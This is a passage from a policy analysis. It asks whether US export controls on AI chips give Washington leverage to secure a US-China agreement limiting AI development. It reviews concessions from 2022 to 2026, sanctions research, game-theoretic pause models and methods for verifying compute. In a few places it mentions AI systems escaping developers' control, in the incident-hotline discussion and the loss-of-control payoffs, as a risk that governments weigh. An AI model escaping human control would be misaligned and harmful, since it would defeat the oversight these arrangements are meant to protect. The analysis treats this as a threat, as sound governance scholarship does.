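The public evidence best fits the first row of the table, though it also shows the distrust of Washington described in the last row. If that reading is right, denying China chips does economic harm but gives Washington little leverage over AI. Chinese disbelief also has a mixed effect on safety. Rendall and colleagues note that complacency makes preventive war less likely but can lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control.

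Convincing Beijing that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is possible, as an advocate of the bargain might suggest in reply, could backfire if Washington does nothing else. Suppose Beijing gives a probability s that AI will bring the United States a DSA, and a probability t that Washington would then honour a deal. Suppose also that a United States with a DSA would certainly dominate China if there were no deal, and that China counts domination as a loss of 1. Signing a deal would reduce China's expected loss by s × t, but would leave an expected loss of s × (1 − t), which also rises with s.

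If s is 0.1 and t is 0.3, these come to 0.03 and 0.07. Raising s to 0.6 makes them 0.18 and 0.42, so China's reason to sign and its reason to fear signing both grow sixfold. If t also rose to 0.7, the figures would be 0.42 and 0.18. Washington therefore has to earn some trust before it tries to frighten Beijing with the prospect of a DSA, and chip denial tends to reduce trust.

Paul Triolo, writing in the Cairo Review, judges that officials in Beijing know the American argument about a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) but have probably not thought through its implications. If they concluded that American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, Triolo thinks they might take action against the island that they would not otherwise have considered. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group similarly expects a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States,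 possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

Washington's mistakes could do as much harm. If it wrongly thinks China is racing to superintelligence, it will expect news of American breakthroughs to make Beijing negotiate, and may mistake Chinese indifference for a bluff. It might then tighten the controls further. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the idea of a race takes hold, China may feel compelled to start racing even if it is not doing so now. If Washington instead wrongly thinks China cares only about applications, it may sell chips that China could later use in a crash programme.

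Chinese doubts about a DSA could also disappear quickly. AlphaGo quickly drew the Chinese military's attention to AI, and a dramatic enough American breakthrough might do the same for superintelligence. Chinese leaders might then conclude, from years of chip restrictions and talk of American dominance, that Washington had been seeking a DSA all along.

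## What chip pressure has obtained from Beijing since 2022

In four years of chip controls, China has made trade concessions and agreed to talk about AI. It has not agreed to the kind of limit on AI development that advocates of the bargain want, such as a cap on the size of training runs. A trade concession settles a commercial dispute, and an agreement to talk requires China to give up almost nothing, so neither is much evidence that China would accept such a limit.

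It is also hard to tell what caused each result. Washington raised tariffs on China in the same years that it tightened and loosened its chip controls, so a concession that came soon after a chip rule may have been a response to the tariffs.

### Controls and countermeasures, 2022 to 2024

The United States attached no demand to its October 2022 controls, and Beijing first responded that December by filing a complaint with the World Trade Organization. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. In July, days after the Dutch government published its controls on chipmaking machines, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. China produces about 98 percent of the world's primary gallium.

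Beijing's later countermeasures came more quickly after new American rules. It announced licence requirements for graphite exports three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the chip controls in October 2023. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The chip controls very probably caused these measures, because China's response came within days and hit the same industry.

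The two governments also reached two understandings on AI in this period. In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. The Chinese delegation objected to the controls at the meeting, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

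In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This went further than agreeing to talk, but it limits a single use of AI, one that neither country was known to want, and leaves both free to build any models they like. Beijing got no relief from the chip controls in exchange, since Washington tightened them sixteen days later.

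### Chips for rare earths in 2025

China's strongest countermeasure, restricting rare earth exports, began as a response to tariffs. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, Beijing required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Car factories in several countries soon ran short of magnets. Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and restricted chip-design software in May.

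After negotiators met in London in June, China began approving more magnet exports, and Washington lifted the restrictions on design software in early July. When Washington allowed H20 sales again two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips had been part of the deal over magnets. His remark is the clearest official statement that Washington has bargained with AI chips. In exchange, the United States regained access to magnets that American companies had been able to buy freely in March.

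The same thing happened on a larger scale in the autumn. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced rare-earth controls modelled partly on American chip rules. They would have covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and officials would have reviewed exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce.

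The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the terms. China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would also end its investigations of American semiconductor companies and buy soybeans. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the United States suspended that rule in exchange for China suspending the October controls. The White House's list includes no limit on AI and no easing of the controls on AI chips.

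Export controls had some bargaining value here, because China gave up something to have one of them suspended. But the truce can just as well count as a success for Chinese pressure. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after enforcing it for about six weeks, and China gave up controls it had announced only three weeks before the meeting. On both measures, the two governments ended up roughly where they had been in mid-September.

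China has also been slow to keep its promises. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, found more than a year later that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said the Chinese "have learned their lesson" and now carry out their promises step by step, holding something back as leverage in case Washington becomes tougher.

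### The H200 offer and Beijing's refusal

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China was the largest loosening of the controls since they began. If the United States could trade chips for concessions on AI, this was an obvious opportunity to ask for some. The administration required no promises from the Chinese government and asked only for a 25 percent fee, a cost that Nvidia and its customers bear. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, the United States collects the fee through a tariff when the chips pass through its territory on their way to China.

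Beijing then turned away most of the H200s. It had already resisted sales of the H20. In July 2025, two weeks after H20 sales resumed, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials later discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents that H200s were not permitted. By the end of the month Beijing had reportedly conditionally approved a first batch for a few large technology companies. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 H200s in mainland China by November suggests few of the approved chips arrived.

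If Beijing refused the chips to protect its own industry, offering finished chips will gain little in return. If it mainly feared another cutoff, a treaty guaranteeing several years of deliveries might be more attractive. It may also have hoped that Washington would concede more and allow better chips.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Memory would help Huawei make more of its own chips, whereas H200 sales would take customers away from it. Advocates of trading chips for an agreement may therefore have to offer the relief that would most reduce China's dependence on the United States.

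Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted by AsiaOne, says China's gains from its recent dealings with Trump include the easing of the technology embargo, and that the United States gained nothing strategically. The second claim is slightly too strong, given the fee, but Washington did give up its largest available concession without asking for any restraint on AI.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

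Trump went to Beijing in mid-May 2026, four months after the new licensing policy for the H200 took effect. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China agreed to buy an initial 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm products a year through 2028. It also promised to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, which the October 2025 truce was supposed to have settled.

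The White House list contains nothing about AI or chips. It does announce a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a category that presumably excludes advanced chips. The two governments also described the trade results differently. China's commerce ministry announced mutual tariff cuts, but Fortune (2026) noted that the American fact sheet did not mention tariffs. A Heritage Foundation review (2026) found no structural change in the relationship.

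About two weeks later, BIS issued guidance on a loophole that may have let Chinese AI companies get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said that a 2023 licence requirement already covered such sales, according to Quartz (2026). So Washington did not offer looser chip controls at the summit, and it kept enforcing the existing ones afterwards.

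### The state visit and the incident hotline

AI became a formal subject of negotiation in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry's announcement that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States. It was the first under that mechanism, but the two countries had also met in Geneva in 2024, under Biden. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

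Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. The governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The list also includes two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta and tariff reductions on $30 billion of trade. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's confirmation of the AI items, which is worded almost identically. The main difference is that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

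The hotline could help if an AI system escaped its developers' control or attacked foreign networks, because a government could use it to explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the hotline does not restrict what either country builds. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

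The agreement can be explained without chip pressure. Both countries benefit from a hotline, and China had said two weeks earlier that it was ready for AI talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met. The licensing policy was also looser then than a year earlier.

More surprisingly, President Trump resisted going further. On 24 September he said that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China's position was the same. Xi, by contrast, said publicly that the technology must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). A general call for human control commits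 China to very little, so nobody knows whether Xi would have accepted binding limits, but he could hardly concede a limit that Trump did not want.

### The November rule and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to use the AI dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days later the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on remote access. The bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

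Bessent's department was thus negotiating with China about AI while it drafted the chip rule. It could easily have connected the two, for example by delaying the rule if Beijing accepted joint testing of frontier models. Neither his speech nor the rule's announcement suggested such an exchange. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi at a regional summit in Shenzhen.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi did not let the dispute spoil his meeting with Trump. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Xi met Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chip controls or rare earths.

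Beijing then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to expire on 27 November. On 24 November, the day after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force.

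Advocates of pressure can find some support here. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by China Money Network, thinks China badly needs to stop further export controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. In her view, the new rule made Beijing more accommodating. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

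But this suspension lasts two months, while the previous one lasted a year. It ends seventeen days after the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, so Beijing can quickly bring back the ban if the talks go badly. A government preparing to retaliate but waiting to see what Trump would offer might have done the same. In any case, leaving a ban suspended is a trade concession.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments hold to it, this agreement is broader than the nuclear statement of 2024. It still limits only how AI is used, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign in advance.

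BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety but gives no terms. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treating the guardrails as a commitment would be unwise before either government publishes them.

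### Whether tighter controls brought more agreement

If chip pressure led Beijing to negotiate, most agreements on AI should have followed periods of tightening. The table lists each main result with the most recent large change in American chip policy.

| Result | Kind of result | Last large change in chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023: AI talks | Agreement to talk | Tightened a month earlier |
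| November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons | Limit on use | Tightened a year earlier |
| June 2025: more magnet exports | Trade concession | Tightened in April and May |
| October 2025: rare-earth controls suspended | Trade concession | Tightened a month earlier |
| May 2026: aircraft, farm goods, rare earths | Trade concession | Loosened in January |
| September 2026: AI dialogue and hotline | Agreement to talk | Loosened in January |
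| November 2026: humans in military decisions | Limit on use | Tightened the same day |

Agreements on AI followed both tightening and loosening of chip controls, so the timing gives little reason to think that the controls caused them. Seven cases are too few to rule out an effect, especially since the presidents tend to announce agreements when they meet, whether or not chip policy has recently changed. China's trade concessions in 2025 did follow new US restrictions, but they mainly reversed restrictions that China had imposed that same year.

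No official statement about these episodes includes an offer to ease the controls in exchange for limits on AI development. The Biden administration refused to negotiate over the controls. The Trump administration negotiated over them, but it wanted magnets and money. When the two governments were finally discussing AI, by autumn 2026, Trump did not want new limits on it. A secret offer is possible, but it would be odd for Trump to offer China chips in private in exchange for limits he opposed in public.

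The bargain that Goldstein and Salib propose has therefore never been tried. Neither critics citing these four years nor advocates citing the hotline can prove whether it works. Advocates also have to explain why an American government would offer it.

The same events are more damaging to the idea that falling behind would by itself lead Beijing to seek limits. There is no public sign that Beijing proposed a ceiling on AI development in return for chips at any point in those four years. A defender can fairly reply that the pressure was never strong enough, because Chinese companies smuggled and rented chips throughout and Washington kept changing its policy. But if so, no one has yet seen how China behaves under effective chip denial.

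### How often economic pressure works

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, is the best-known collection of other attempts to change a government's policy by economic means. Its 2007 edition examines 204 uses of sanctions since the First World War. It scores each from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. By that measure, 34 percent succeeded.

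Sanctions succeeded in 51 percent of cases when they sought modest policy changes and in 30 percent when they sought major ones. A hotline would be a modest demand, and a ten-year slowdown in AI would be a major one. Sanctions meant to weaken a rival's military, the category closest to denying chips purely as prevention, succeeded in 31 percent of cases.

Robert Pape, of the University of Chicago, thought even these figures were far too high. In a 1997 article he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, or about 4 percent of all cases. In 18 of the others, he argued, the country imposing sanctions had got its way by using force. In eight the target had not conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied that Pape demanded too much, because governments usually combine sanctions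 with other tools and the sanctions can still make a difference. Much of the gap between 34 and 4 percent comes from this disagreement about when sanctions deserve credit.

The trade truce of 2025 would probably not count at all by Pape's standard. It might count as a modest success by the book's standard, though it is debatable which country succeeded.

Both figures also have a selection problem, because such collections consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed rather than only threatened. Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions. If 40 give in at once, it sanctions only the remaining 60. If 15 of those later give in, sanctions appear to work 25 percent of the time, although economic pressure worked in 55 of the 100 cases. Daniel Drezner made this argument in 2003, with evidence that coercion often succeeds before any sanctions begin. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin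 Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi later assembled 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that include threats as well as sanctions.

Threats can work better than sanctions already imposed because the target still has something to save by complying. A government that has refused to comply and come under sanctions has shown that it would rather bear them, and it starts to adapt. China has been adapting to the chip controls since 2022, so it would gain less from their removal now than it would have then. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 are an example of an effective threat. Their most far-reaching parts were not due to take effect until 1 December, and Washington made concessions a month before that.

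The success of threats in general may not carry over to China and AI. Many cases in the larger collection are trade disputes, often between friendly countries over goods of limited importance. Governments may also be more likely to make a threat when they expect it to work, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is more discouraging for the bargaining strategy. He found that governments are most eager to sanction their rivals, but rivals concede less than allies do. A state that expects further conflict worries that a concession today will weaken it in the next dispute and invite new demands. In the 1970s South Korea, an American ally, dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened its economic and military ties. North Korea has built nuclear weapons despite decades of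 sanctions.

In simplified form, a target gives in if

H > M + e × L,

where H is the harm from the sanctions, M the immediate cost of meeting the demand, e how likely the target thinks further conflict is, and L what the concession would cost it in that conflict. Take H as 6, M as 3 and L as 10. An ally that puts e at 0.1 faces a cost of 4 and gives in, while a rival that puts it at 0.5 faces a cost of 8 and refuses. The harm and the demand are the same for both.

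Drezner accepts that rivals may make small concessions when sanctions hurt them much more than the sender, and Beijing's habit of delivering rare earths little by little fits his account. A one-sided limit on Chinese AI would be a large concession with a high L, since it would weaken China in any later dispute over Taiwan or trade. A limit that bound American laboratories equally would weaken China less. If that reduced L from 10 to 4, the rival's cost would fall to 5 and it would give in without more pressure.

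## Whether a bargain could be verified and kept

A limit on AI that bound American and Chinese laboratories equally would harm China less than a limit on Chinese laboratories alone, but each government would need to know the other was complying. China would also need a reason to think the United States would keep its promises if American AI later pulled far ahead.

### What the two sides could exchange

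A bargain would mainly limit AI development in both countries. They could cap the computing power used in any one training run, or restrict recursive self-improvement by making companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Each country would declare its AI chips and let the other's inspectors count them. Washington could also offer chips, access to American models, or assurances that it would not use AI to threaten Communist rule. It could cut off access to models more easily than it could take back chips, so offering access would be less risky for the United States but worth less to China.

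If both countries paused, China would remain in second place. It would gain some protection from a sudden American breakthrough and from an accident in an American laboratory, but it would give up its chance of overtaking the United States. Beijing would find that a good trade only if it was afraid enough of losing control of AI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. If a country wins safely, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both get −C. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a country's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none.

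Pausing does not end the contest in this game. One country still builds superintelligence eventually, and the frontrunner is still the favourite, so the laggard's second place is part of the deal. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard joins it only if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

where P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause, and σ is larger the less a lead in capability settles who wins. With σ at 0.1, one of the values in the paper, the formula gives these results.

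| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause | Winner's advantage W | Smallest C at which the laggard pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 1 | 3.6 |
| 88% | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The further behind China is, the more strongly it must fear a loss of control before it will pause, because a paused rival gives it a rare chance to overtake. Suppose C is 3. Two equally strong countries would each pause if they were sure that the other would. But if the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races.

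That counts against the idea that a losing China would settle, though less so if the frontrunner's lead is overwhelming. Suppose W is 1 and the laggard does not fear losing control. Racing is then worth 0.20 more to the laggard than pausing if the frontrunner's chance of winning is 88 percent. If that chance is 98 percent, racing is worth only about 0.05 more, which a small concession could offset.

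The game is a simplification in which each country chooses only once, both put the same value on C, and neither can secretly break a pause. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but most of their evidence is Western, such as open letters, American opinion polls and an order by President Biden that his successor revoked. Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown in September, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

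### A draft agreement to halt development

The moratorium game models whether two governments would want to pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supposes that they do and drafts the treaty. The United States and China would lead a council that governs it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so no company could legally train another on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

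The draft also bans research that would make frontier models more capable. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 percent of top speed would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

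Export controls would continue under this plan, but they would apply to countries that refused to join, and China would help enforce them. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. They reason that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. They also admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

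Both the treaty and the moratorium game depend on governments fearing a loss of control. Losing the AI race is not China's reason for signing in either one, and in the game it makes China less willing to sign.

### Checking chips and training runs

Inspectors could begin counting chips in declared data centres almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could leave cameras to check that the chips stayed in place between visits.

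Chips could also report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method, in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world and the delays show roughly where it is. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could fake its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a cruder test, in which a customer has to send back certain chips at short notice. Washington could try such methods under its current export controls before a treaty depended on them.

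Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is for a data centre's operator to declare how it used the chips' time, and for inspectors to rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. These accounts have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40 percent of top speed. An unexplained 1 percent of the month's chip-hours would therefore be enough to break the proposed treaty. A higher limit on training would allow larger errors.

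Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. The chips could still be used to answer customers' questions, but not to train a large model efficiently alongside thousands of others. Checking declared work by running it again is harder, because it requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak their secrets.

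In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of development. Leicht and Singer still called the science "nascent" in September 2026. Where the technology is not ready, inspectors can often compensate with more access, but each government then has to let a rival's inspectors further into its most valuable data centres.

### Hidden facilities and better algorithms

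According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the checks fail first where a country hides chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Verifying the halt treaty would require finding clusters about 600 times smaller.

Ownership records help, but they have large gaps. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

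Chip denial has probably made this problem worse. The owners of smuggled chips have had strong reason to keep them out of any register, and Beijing may not know where they all are. If it declared only the chips it knew about, American inspectors who found others might take an honest mistake for cheating.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking from the factory to the data centre to keep working even if the treaty's limits fall much lower. Export controls help by concentrating compute in fewer countries. But inspectors would also have to monitor a growing Chinese chip industry, and Beijing might be unwilling to admit them to factories it built to escape American control.

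Better algorithms could threaten a bargain even if inspectors find every large cluster. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers came up with around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need a large test that inspectors might notice.

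To verify a bargain, governments would have to watch people as well as chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automatic review of companies' code. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows inspections anywhere at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no government has ever demanded one.

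Automated research would weaken these methods, because AI systems do not become whistleblowers and a government can copy them without hiring anyone. Closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people, but inspectors have to find the systems first.

### How much compute China could safely have

A country that suspects cheating needs time to respond before the cheat gets ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much time it would have. In its model, the follower starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly carries on, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

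The model assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that waits two years before cheating catches up in only 5.7 months, although neither country's AI has improved in the meantime.

Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. Successful cheating is worth 3.2 and leaves the victim with 0.6. If the victim finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

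3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5,

where q is the chance that the other side finds out in time. That chance has to be at least 32 percent. The faster the follower can catch up, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach it, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

At the model's assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new chips or larger benefits from cooperating. In the model, requiring the parties to do equal amounts of safety research extends the 18.9 months to 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable.

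The next table shows what happens if the follower has more compute. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the compute ratios in the first column are the squares of the follower's relative research speeds.

| Leader's compute to follower's | Time to catch up at the start | Monitoring needed, compared with the first row | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|---|---|
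| About 58 to 1 | 12.0 months | 1 | 18.9 months |
| About 14 to 1 | 9.1 months | 1.3 times | 8.0 months |
| About 6 to 1 | 7.6 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 months |
| About 2 to 1 | 6.0 months | 2.0 times | Cannot start |
| 1 to 1 | 4.4 months | 2.7 times | Cannot start |

In these rows, the follower also learns less from the leader, and in the last two it learns nothing. If China had equal compute and kept copying American ideas, it would catch up in less than 4.4 months.

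The main example assumes a much larger compute gap than the real one, which recent estimates put at about 6 to 1. At that ratio, the agreement would last less than three months. Even at the 12 to 1 ratio that Rhodium Group expects from strict enforcement, it would last less than eight months.

A compute lead gives Washington more time to respond if China cheats, but China may refuse to sign unless Washington eases the chip controls. Moving from a 14-to-1 compute ratio to equal compute would roughly double the monitoring required. If monitoring cost half as much as the model assumes, two countries with equal compute could start an agreement, but the agreement would last only about five months by the paper's formula.

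Better security at American laboratories could offset part of a concession on chips. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents chip restrictions, lengthens the catch-up time by 1.3 months, while halving the flow of ideas from the leader lengthens it by 2.9 months. The AI Futures Project's plan would increase that flow by requiring developers to publish their training methods, although this openness would also make cheating easier to detect.

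The model derives its payoffs from values that are not based on evidence, as the paper acknowledges, so the dates illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In the main example, the paused leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting, so a follower would gain from cheating only if it could use its temporary lead.

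China would worry at least as much about American cheating. The model assumes that, throughout the pause, China would have 12 months to respond to it. If that time also shrinks as American compute grows, the agreement in the main example lasts 12.4 months instead of 18.9.

### Why American promises are hard to believe

Monitoring can show whether the United States is keeping a promise today, but not what it would do after gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), when China might no longer be able to respond. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even then. A believable assurance would make second place less frightening, which has a large effect in the moratorium game. When W is cut from 1 to 0.5, the fear that the laggard needs before it pauses falls from 3.6 to 1.3.

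Patell and Guest find that money already spent would do little to prove that the United States was sincere. Governments often show sincerity by making sacrifices, but an American government that planned to dominate China would gladly spend the same amount to avoid a preventive war, since it would gain even more than a sincere government from being left alone until it was ready.

A government can also tie its hands by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking a promise. For example, it might make the promise publicly so that voters and allies would hold it to account. This reassures China only if breaking the promise would hurt an aggressive government at least as much as domination would benefit it. If domination is worth 100 to that government and the damage to America's reputation would set it back only 5, the promise offers little reassurance. American voters might not punish a president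 for breaking a promise to China, and other countries could do little to a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Such promises weaken over time because a penalty that looks severe today may become trivial as American power grows, and because leaders and their intentions can change. This is the commitment problem in Powell's model of war, with the added difficulty that China cannot know who will decide whether to keep them.

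The United States could give the strongest assurance by building only AI systems that cannot help subdue another country, or that refuse to. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and China would have to be sure that no secret model existed. A model that was good at science might still invent a decisive weapon, or help build a successor without the safeguards.

Some weaker measures are available now. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that describe how their models should behave. The government could adopt strict rules for its own use of AI, with an audit whenever anyone removed a safeguard. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint and promise not to strike first with weapons developed by AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike and told about secret weapons programmes and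 covert operations, which the executive can now largely keep from it. A law requiring this would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved American forces and that lasted, or was expected by the president to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

Regular diplomacy would help too, and some has begun. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their November agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI is a weaker assurance, since neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just approved what an AI proposed.

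Patell and Guest think that no single measure of this kind would be enough, but that several together might be enough if Beijing was unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage was possible or whether Washington would abuse one. If Beijing was certain that such an advantage was possible and that Washington would abuse it, the United States would need something more drastic.

Patell and Guest's most concrete suggestion is to place many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Washington would then depend on foreign data centres much as Chinese companies that rent American chips do now. The arrangement might still fail, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could perhaps seize the chips or manage without them. Patell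 and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept this today.
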